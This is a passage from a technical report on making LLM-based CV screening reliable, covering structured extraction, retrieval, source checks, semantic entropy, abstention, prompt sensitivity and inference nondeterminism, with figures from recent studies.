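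Many suppliers can force the output to fit a schema by blocking any token that would break the format. This guarantees a valid format, but the value can still be wrong. For example, "2016" fits a year field even when the CV gives 2014. *LLMStructBench* (2026) therefore scores valid format and correct values separately. A badly designed schema can also cause hallucinations. If it requires a four-digit graduation year and the CV doesn't give one, the model has to invent it, so every field needs a permitted value that means "not stated".

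Very long schemas also cause failures. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus on 35 PDF documents with 12,867 fields in total. None produced valid output for a financial-reporting schema with 369 fields. Newer models may do better, and a provider can avoid the problem by extracting a CV in several parts, each with a short schema.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of field. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025), Claude 4 got 97.7% of dates right on artificial CVs but only 73.1% of long text fields. Adding a processing step that accounted for page layout raised long-text accuracy to 82.5%. For job descriptions, it may be safer to have the model mark where a passage starts and ends and let software copy it.

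Some evidence suggests that extraction with sources works. *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026) reports a check of 100 fields from ten scientific papers. The model had filled 41 fields, and the source text clearly supported 40 of them. It had correctly left the other 59 blank. However, one person did the checking, and a sample of 59 blanks with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

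The quotations make the output longer, so each call is slower and more expensive. Fixed fields also discard anything the provider did not foresee, such as an applicant's explanation of a career break.

### Retrieval

In retrieval, search software ranks the passages in a collection and copies only the best few into the prompt. A person can later compare the model's answer with those passages. A CV parser does not need retrieval because the CV is already in the prompt, but the scorer may need it to judge a foreign degree.

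Giving a model the relevant source text helps prevent false statements. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models cited in their answers. OpenAI's o3 invented or misquoted 34.7% of its citations when it had neither sample answers nor the text of the laws. Every model's error rate for citations was lower when the prompt contained the text of the laws.

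A retrieval system first has to find that text. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) recounts an early study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading commercial legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time despite using retrieval. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems that they had built for research. Each paired one of four language models with a search method, either BM25, which matches keywords, or E5, which compares vectors. The questions, 317 from a benchmark and 142 written by a legal expert, covered the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and a national civil code. The table shows, for six of the systems, the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

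| Search and model | Benchmark, GDPR | Benchmark, civil code | Expert's questions, GDPR | Expert's questions, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

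The expert's questions confirm the benchmark's ranking only in broad terms, although Das and colleagues conclude that they confirm it. BM25 with GPT-5 did best on the benchmark, but on the expert's civil-code questions it did no better than one of the Llama systems, and GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates. A provider that chose from the benchmark alone would have picked the wrong system. The exact figures also call for some caution because, for several systems, the published rate for contradicted claims alone is higher than the rate for contradicted and unsupported claims together, which would be impossible if both used the same labels.

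Longer answers are more likely to contain a false statement. On the GDPR benchmark, only 1.5% of the claims from BM25 with GPT-5 were unsupported or contradicted, but each answer contained about 18 claims, and one answer in five had at least one such claim. At the same error rate, a screening summary with four claims would give a recruiter fewer false statements on average than one with eighteen.

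Systems also often had trouble with questions that contained a false premise. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. The provider of a screening system writes the prompts, so it can avoid false premises by asking whether the applicant holds a relevant certificate before asking which one.

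Retrieval can make answers worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge a typical retrieval system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the 16 highest-ranked passages for each question were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The experts judged 62% of GPT-4o's responses factual with retrieval, down from 68% without it. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant. When the search missed an essential fact, Llama 3.1 8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval.

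Kim and colleagues then tried rewriting the search query and using a model trained on the experts' judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. The combination beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, but the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval.

A provider should therefore test its scorer with and without retrieval. It should also separately measure how often the right passage reaches the prompt and how often the model reads that passage correctly, because better search won't fix a misreading. For degree equivalence, a current official list and an exact lookup by country and qualification may be enough. Somebody has to keep that list up to date, and retrieved passages add to the cost of every call.

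### Checking the output against the source

After the model returns a value and a quotation, software can look for both in the CV. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) sets out a sensible order for these checks, although, despite the title, they cannot eliminate hallucinations. The software first looks for an exact match, then for a near match that allows for formatting differences. Next, it looks for an expected label beside the value, such as "Total" on an invoice or "Graduated" on a CV. Finally, it compares fields with one another. For a CV, it could require every job to end after it began.

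String matching is fast enough to run on every quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports checking 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals in about eleven minutes and finding 90.1% of them word for word in the source. Not every miss was a hallucination, since about 37% of the misses concerned a single trait whose evidence came from a database field that the check did not search. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used near matching and found no adequate match for 6% to 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations, depending on how close a match the researchers required. A provider should expect several per cent of quotations to fail such a check, some of them for harmless reasons.

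A match between a model's output and the source document shows only that the words are in the document. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of data extraction from chemistry articles, the model put 15 of 235 extracted numbers in the wrong field, although they did appear in the article. For this reason, *TASCopilot* (2026), a research assistant for physicists, treats whether a quotation supports its value as a separate judgment. A CV parser can record the year an applicant started a job as their graduation year, and the year will still match the CV. A label check or a comparison between fields would catch some of these errors.

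String matching also works poorly on prose. Only half of the text snippets in *VERDICT* had strong word-for-word support in the article. A provider can check a rewritten statement with an entailment model. This is a language model, often a small one, that assesses whether one text follows from another. It takes a passage from the CV and a statement from the summary, and labels the statement as supported, contradicted or neither. If the CV has "assisted the project lead" and the summary has "led projects", most of the words match, but the statement does not follow. For a longer summary, the software first has to split the text into single claims.

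A large language model can do the same job and may better handle claims that draw on several parts of a CV, but it requires another call and makes its own grading errors. It must receive both the CV and the summary, because it cannot detect from the summary alone that a plausible certificate mentioned there is missing from the CV.

None of these methods catches an omission, because there is no statement to check. They also can't resolve a contradiction within the CV. If the CV gives both 2014 and 2016 for the same event, a statement with either year passes.

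A check can report a degree of match instead of a simple pass or fail. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets. SCILIRE shows the reviewer how closely each value matches the source and can bring up the three most relevant paragraphs, so the reviewer does not have to search the whole document.

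### Asking several times and measuring disagreement

Source checks can't help when the scorer uses knowledge from its training, for instance to judge whether a foreign diploma is advanced. The provider can instead ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Wording varies even when the meaning does not, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is

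SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If the supplier reveals token probabilities, the software can calculate p(c) from them. Otherwise it can use the share of samples in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues found worked about as well.

Suppose five samples about the diploma are "advanced", "an advanced diploma", "advanced level", "intermediate" and "entry level". The first three form one group, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

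SE = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.37 bits.

Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0 bits, and five with different meanings would give 2.32 bits. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered D, A, B, D and C to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, which gives 1.92 bits. The provider sets a threshold using cases with known answers and refers any case above it to a person.

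Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. A random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random correct one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, and would be 50% for guessing. They withheld the reference passages because models that had them made too few errors to study, so the result is more relevant to questions answered from memory than to CV parsing.

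The software can also group answers wrongly. In one of their examples, it treated answers as disagreeing because some gave a full date and others only the year. A CV parser would constantly have this problem unless it first put all dates into one format. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses the possibility that the software is more likely to merge two different answers when their meanings are close. "Managed the team" and "managed the team's budget" are close in meaning, but the difference matters to a recruiter.

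Five samples cost roughly five times as much as one. Grouping them by meaning takes 4 to 10 comparisons with an entailment model, each in both directions, though answers that are just a year or a yes or no can be grouped without one. Researchers testing code generation have cut the number of samples from 25 to 10 and then to 5 as models have become more expensive, according to *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026).

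The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. If a two-column layout causes the parser to attach a date to the wrong job, it may do so in all five samples, giving a semantic entropy of 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that four models repeated in all of 15 samples. On these errors, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above correct ones between 36% and 54% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for errors that varied. This poor result follows almost directly from how they selected the errors. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones.

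Common misconceptions cause the same difficulty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports only 58% for semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

Agreement among a model's answers may be even less informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model were the same rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning. The chance of matching wrong answers rose in all ten comparisons. Agreement among five samples is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. This is not a reason to switch reasoning off, because it also made the models wrong much less often.

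A second model from another company can help catch consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that drawing three samples from each of two models reduced false agreement in generated programs. For a CV parser, the provider could extract the important fields with two models and send any field on which they differ for review.

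### Abstention by prompt

The checks above let software withhold an answer, but the provider can also ask the model itself to abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, gives the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

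The researchers tested the I-CALM prompt on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. After each abstention, they made the model guess, to see whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a correct one. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. Over 1,000 questions, I-CALM led to about 317 fewer wrong answers and 89 fewer correct ones.

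Simply telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced errors further, to 22% of its answers, but the model then answered only 29% of the questions. Another method ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and released only the most confident ones, matching the number that I-CALM released. With this method, 32% of the released answers were wrong, slightly fewer than with I-CALM. I-CALM did better than this method for the other two models compared.

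The model does not follow the announced points closely. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which exceeds the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 0.7. A model that judged its chances accurately and followed this rule would get at most 30% of its answers wrong, not 36%. In another test, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. The model should then have answered only when its chance of being correct was above 99%, but about 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. The points give only rough control, so a provider has to find the right setting by experiment.

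All of these questions relied on the model's memory. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a small test with documents, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed all false answers from GPT-4o, but the model also abstained on one of the ten questions it could have answered. A separate gate blocked answers that scored poorly on agreement between samples, stability under rewording and overlap with the document. It let through all ten answerable questions but missed seven of the ten cases in which two sources contradicted each other, because the model had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. For GPT-4o, combining the gate with the instruction gave the same results as the instruction alone. The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5, which followed instructions less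 reliably.

### Abstention by training

A provider with access to a model's parameters can train it to state its confidence accurately. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

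They first put a confidence target in each prompt and used the t/(1 − t) penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. This failed because the model abstained about equally often at every target, and it abstained too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

In the more successful design, the model gave an answer and a confidence p, and software decided whether to release the answer. The reward was 2pv − p², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², or q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. For q = 0.6, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while a stated confidence of 100% earns only 0.2. A third design took the confidence from the critic, a network that estimates the expected reward during training.

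They trained the small model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. When trained with the 2pv − p² reward, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. Its confidence was therefore a better guide to which answers to trust, although it solved 40% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68%. Training with this reward did not lower accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

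Some of this carried over to factual questions, which the training had not included. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the figure rose from 56% before training to 70%, compared with 84% for GPT-5. Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA as comparable to that of leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 45 percentage points, so neither model's confidence would be a safe basis for deciding which answers to release without further adjustment.

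Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector that estimates the chance that a proposed answer to a question is correct, leaving the answering model unchanged. They trained it on 8,000 answers and used 500 further questions to adjust its estimates. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system released answers to 31% of the questions instead of 20%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, where they did not readjust the estimates, 43% of the released answers were wrong, and the system scored worse than one that never answered. A selector adjusted on one employer's CVs may fail in the same way on another's.

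### What abstention costs

For a system that can abstain, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a parser extracts 1,000 fields and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. The provider sets a threshold that withholds 150 fields, including 40 of the wrong ones. This leaves 20 errors in 850 fields, so coverage is 85% and selective risk is 2.4%. Withholding 150 fields at random would have removed about nine errors and left the rate at about 6%, so the improvement comes entirely from which fields the threshold withholds.

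The other 110 withheld fields were correct. If each CV has 20 fields, the 1,000 fields come from 50 applicants, and the system refers an average of three fields per applicant. At a minute per field, the employer's recruiters would spend two and a half hours checking all 150, although the provider sets the threshold and can advertise the 2.4%.

If nobody checks the fields, a scorer that treats a blank as a missing qualification will mark applicants down for lacking degrees that the parser had read correctly. The scorer therefore has to distinguish "not stated" from "withheld". Some groups of applicants will probably be affected more than others, because unusual layouts and foreign qualifications are likely to trigger more abstentions, so the provider should measure coverage for each group.

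A stricter threshold usually brings diminishing returns. In the example, recruiters check fewer than four fields for each error they find. If withholding another 150 fields caught only 10 more errors, selective risk would fall to 1.4%, but recruiters would check 15 fields for each additional error. The remaining errors passed every check, so recruiters have no warning about them.

### What a provider can do without retraining the model

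A provider that rents its model can use most of these safeguards, because they need only the model's text output. They include fixed fields, quotations, retrieval, source checks, counting disagreements between samples, and prompting the model to abstain. The provider can't change the rewards used in training, and it usually can't read the model's internal state.

A developer using a rented model can still train a separate component if it has enough examples with known answers. This could be a selector like the one Terven and colleagues built, or a detector that reads an open model's internal state while that model processes the rented model's answer. In one test by Tan and colleagues on consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that read Llama 3.1 70B's internal state ranked wrong and correct answers in the right order 87% of the time, compared with 83% for a detector that read Qwen's own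 internal state.

For the screening system, the provider should start with short schemas that allow "not stated" and with a string match that checks every value and quotation against the source. Both are easy to add and suit a task in which the source is always available. An entailment check makes sense for the written reasons and summaries. Repeated sampling is worth the extra computation mainly for judgments that have no source text, and a second model is worth it mainly for fields that could decide an application. Prompting the model to abstain is also easy to add, but the provider has to test how many correct answers the model then withholds.

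The thresholds for all of these depend on the model that produced the test cases. If the supplier replaces that model, the same threshold may withhold a different share of fields and miss different errors, so the provider has to measure both again.

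## How wording, layout and order change the output

A provider can test a system that scores CVs by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of two paragraphs, and seeing whether the score changes. It can't check the score against the CV itself, because a CV doesn't state what score its owner deserves. In tests on small open models, the score often changes after such edits, though some of the variation occurs even when the input stays the same.

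### Five sources of variation

Several people make choices that can change an applicant's score in the screening system. The provider writes the prompt, choosing its phrasing, the order of the criteria and the characters that separate its parts. The employer may then edit some of it, for instance by rewording the job requirements. The applicant decides how to phrase and lay out the CV, and the software that turns a PDF into text may scramble it. If one prompt contains several CVs, their order can also affect the scores. The model may also return different outputs for the same input.

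The provider controls some of these sources, but not how applicants write. Applicants who write to manipulate the score are a separate problem, because they adapt to whatever the provider does.

### Different outputs from identical input

Language models often give different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero, which should prevent this by removing the random draw from sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

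The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The same input can produce different outputs because a server handles requests from many customers together and adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers are. People often attribute the variation to processors that work in parallel and finish in a random order, but the researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

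These rounding differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. Every later token then depends on the changed text. Batch size is one of several causes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which the number and type of graphics processors, and the precision of the arithmetic, also changed the answers and accuracy of reasoning models.

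A scorer that outputs only a number has few tokens that can be swapped for others. If it writes out its reasons first, an early swap can change the reasons and then the score.

### How rewording reaches the probabilities

A change in the input affects the output through the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents one position in the text inside the model. Each layer recalculates it, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last position. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses this to relate a change in wording to a change in output.

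Let h₀ be the hidden state for one prompt, h₁ the hidden state for a reworded version, and π(y|h) the probability of a particular next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve near a point by a straight line with the same slope, so the change in output is roughly the slope times the change in input. With many dimensions, the slope is a vector called the gradient, written ∇:

log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y|h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

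The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). To the same approximation, this gives

|log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y|h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The token's log probability changes by at most the steepness of the output at h₀ (the length of the gradient) times the distance that the rewording moved the hidden state. If the gradient has length 0.02 and the distance is 10, the bound is 0.2, so a token with a probability of 50% could end up anywhere between about 41% and 61%.

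Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind closer together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, which allows their outputs to differ. When they forced the two prompts' hidden states to be identical at one layer, sensitivity fell, as expected.

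In Qwen1.5-4B, spelling mistakes moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A misspelt word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. In nine of the eleven models, the template also explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

The bound only limits how large the change can be, so a high bound doesn't mean the change will be large. The straight-line approximation holds only for small movements, and a distance of 70 may not be small. That distance is also hard to compare with the image classifier's, because Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length one, and two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart. Some of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer in later layers. The analysis also covers a single next token, while a scorer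 that gives reasons produces hundreds. It is a plausible account of where the variation comes from, but a provider can't use it to predict which applicants will be affected and has to run the system and measure the variation instead.

### Measuring variation on one applicant

Suppose a provider scores one applicant with five equivalent prompts and gets 66, 71, 73, 69 and 72. If the pass mark is 70, the applicant passes with three of the five prompts.

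The best-to-worst spread is the highest score minus the lowest, here 7 points. The average is 70.2 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. None of these figures depends on the pass mark. A spread of 7 would not affect whether someone passed if their scores ranged from 80 to 87.

Sensitivity and consistency can instead be defined on the decisions. Sensitivity is then the share of pairs of prompts that lead to different decisions, and consistency is the share of prompts that give the most common decision. If five prompts split three to two between pass and fail, six of the ten pairs differ, so sensitivity is 60%. Consistency is also 60%, because three of the five prompts give the most common decision. These are the highest sensitivity and lowest consistency possible with five pass-or-fail results.

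Researchers don't all use these words the same way. Errica and colleagues, for example, introduced their own metrics under both names to supplement accuracy. Many studies report a flip rate, the share of alternative versions that change the decision made with a reference version. If the prompt that gave 66 is the reference, three of the other four flip the decision, or 75%. If the prompt that gave 71 is the reference, two do, or 50%. A provider that publishes such a figure therefore has to publish its definition too.

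Average scores and average accuracy can hide changes in individual applicants' results that cancel out. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared the spread between prompts' averages with the spread between prompts on single examples, for four models on eleven datasets. On average, 54% of the spread on single examples disappeared from the averages. Sadrieh therefore prefers to calculate the variance for each example, leaving out examples that a model gets wrong with every prompt because they would otherwise count as perfectly stable.

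### Tests of formatting and phrasing

Early studies found large effects. According to Sadrieh's review, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts on Llama 2 70B; the worst scored 9%. The models tested are now several generations old.

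In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated worked examples in the prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and ARC, a set of science questions.

| Model | Lowest MMLU accuracy | Highest MMLU accuracy | MMLU spread (points) | ARC spread (points) |
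|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |

GPT-4o had an even larger MMLU spread, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an @ sign, but its average was 69.3%, so the question mark was an extreme case. The spread on ARC was much smaller, which suggests that the spread on one task is a poor guide to the spread on another. The separator seems to affect which parts of the prompt the model uses. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, its attention to the right entry was 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces. A screening prompt that contains sample CVs with their correct scores also needs separators.

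*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions per condition. Software replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", or restructured sentences. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and to 93–95% with restructured sentences. These drops are modest, the models are old, and not every change preserved the meaning. In one example, the software replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

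Results for newer models are mixed. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance as open models when researchers altered words or added context, although it was fairly robust to padding. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, found no statistically reliable shift in four models' behaviour across 262 reworded prompts. Before the test, two other models rejected any rewording that changed the meaning, a check that would have improved Alkaeed's word-replacement test. Because the result is an average, changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

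### Tests on CVs

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing the screening system described here. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates, six for each of 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified in each group. They used software to write every CV in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant phrases added, as paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the kind of disorder that text extraction causes. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. The models scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs.

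| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons changed by presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Even the model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate changed its answer in nearly three in ten comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B, extraction disorder had the largest effect (47.2%), followed by AI polish (40.4%), paragraphs (38.0%) and redundant phrases (25.2%). The keyword search looks stable partly because the rewriting kept most of the phrases it searches for.

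A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, and the study counted a tie that became a one-point lead as a change, which probably inflates these rates. The rates may also understate the problem, because both CVs in a pair always switched to the same style, whereas real applicants use different styles. The study included no commercial models, so the rates for a current leading model could be much lower.

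When a model sees several CVs at once, their order can affect which one it chooses. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit of hiring systems, all four models chose the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models chose the weaker CV more than half the time. The researchers also had the models rank four candidates, presented in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was still the most likely to be selected, but that likelihood varied with the order.

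### How much comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated prompt sensitivity. Many benchmarks score answers by matching a fixed format or by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. A correct answer phrased in an unexpected way then counts as wrong, and a new prompt easily changes the phrasing.

To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Under the usual scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar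 results, which supports the argument. Some of the spreads in the separator study may have the same cause, because Su and colleagues used a standard automatic scoring program.

This is strong evidence that average accuracy depends less on wording than earlier studies suggested, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which they present as a sign of stability. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. A benchmark average can stay flat even when individual answers change, so it doesn't measure how much wording could affect a single applicant's result.

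When software applies a pass mark of 70, rigid matching can't explain the difference between scores of 69 and 71, because an evaluator that compares meaning would also treat them as different. Screening systems often contain rigid matching of their own. In one of Alkaeed's examples, a reworded prompt led the model to rename the output field "answer" to "My answer is". A doctor would understand this, but software that searches for "answer" would find nothing. Forcing the output to fit a schema prevents that particular failure.

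The remaining problem mostly affects applicants near the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 70 and changes in wording spread each applicant's scores around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Someone who averages 71 then passes about 66% of the time, and someone who averages 75 passes about 98% of the time. A provider therefore needs to know how many applicants fall within a few points of the pass mark. There could be many if an employer sets the mark high to get a short list from a large field of similar people.

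### Fixing the prompt and the serving software

The easiest measure is for the provider to store each prompt under a version number, together with its separators, criteria order and model settings, and to record which version scored each applicant. This prevents unnoticed edits from changing results. The provider can also give employers form fields for the job requirements instead of access to the whole prompt. Employers will still phrase the requirements differently, so the provider has to test the system with several phrasings.

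Using the same prompt for every applicant makes the process consistent, but that prompt may still score them all badly. The applicant in the example would fail every time with the prompt that gives 66 and pass every time with the one that gives 71. It is therefore worth testing several prompts on CVs with known correct scores before choosing one. Small changes can help a lot, though the effect varies by model. Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator to the prompt, which raised average accuracy on commonsense questions from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 81.7% to 83.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Chen and Xiao found that using the chat format a model was trained on raised Llama 3.1 8B's success at recognising the stronger candidate from 62.2% to 78.1% and lowered its flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6%. Gemma 2 2B also became more accurate, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

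Run-to-run variation needs a different fix. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a separate speed test, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version built for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A provider can do this if it runs the model itself, but with a rented model it depends on what the supplier offers. The provider could also save each result and reuse it if the same CV arrives again. This costs almost nothing, but it only preserves whatever the first run produced.

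### Normalising documents

The provider can reduce the effect of layout by giving the scorer only the parser's fixed fields, always in the same order. Standard job titles and date formats also remove some differences in phrasing. Chen and Xiao included a program that matched fixed phrases and years of experience. Its flip rate was zero, but they built the test to produce that result, so it doesn't show how well normalisation works on real CVs.

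The main drawback is that layout can now cause errors in the parser instead. If the parser attaches a date to the wrong job, the scorer receives a tidy record that contains the mistake but not the original layout. Correcting spelling should help, since spelling mistakes changed hidden states more than synonyms did in Liu and Chu's tests, but it would remove relevant evidence about applicants for a copy-editing job.

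The provider can rewrite a set of CVs without changing the facts and score them again to see how much wording and structure still affect the scores after normalisation. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model reword and restructure a CV while keeping the qualifications, number of jobs and approximate length the same.

### Averaging and shuffling

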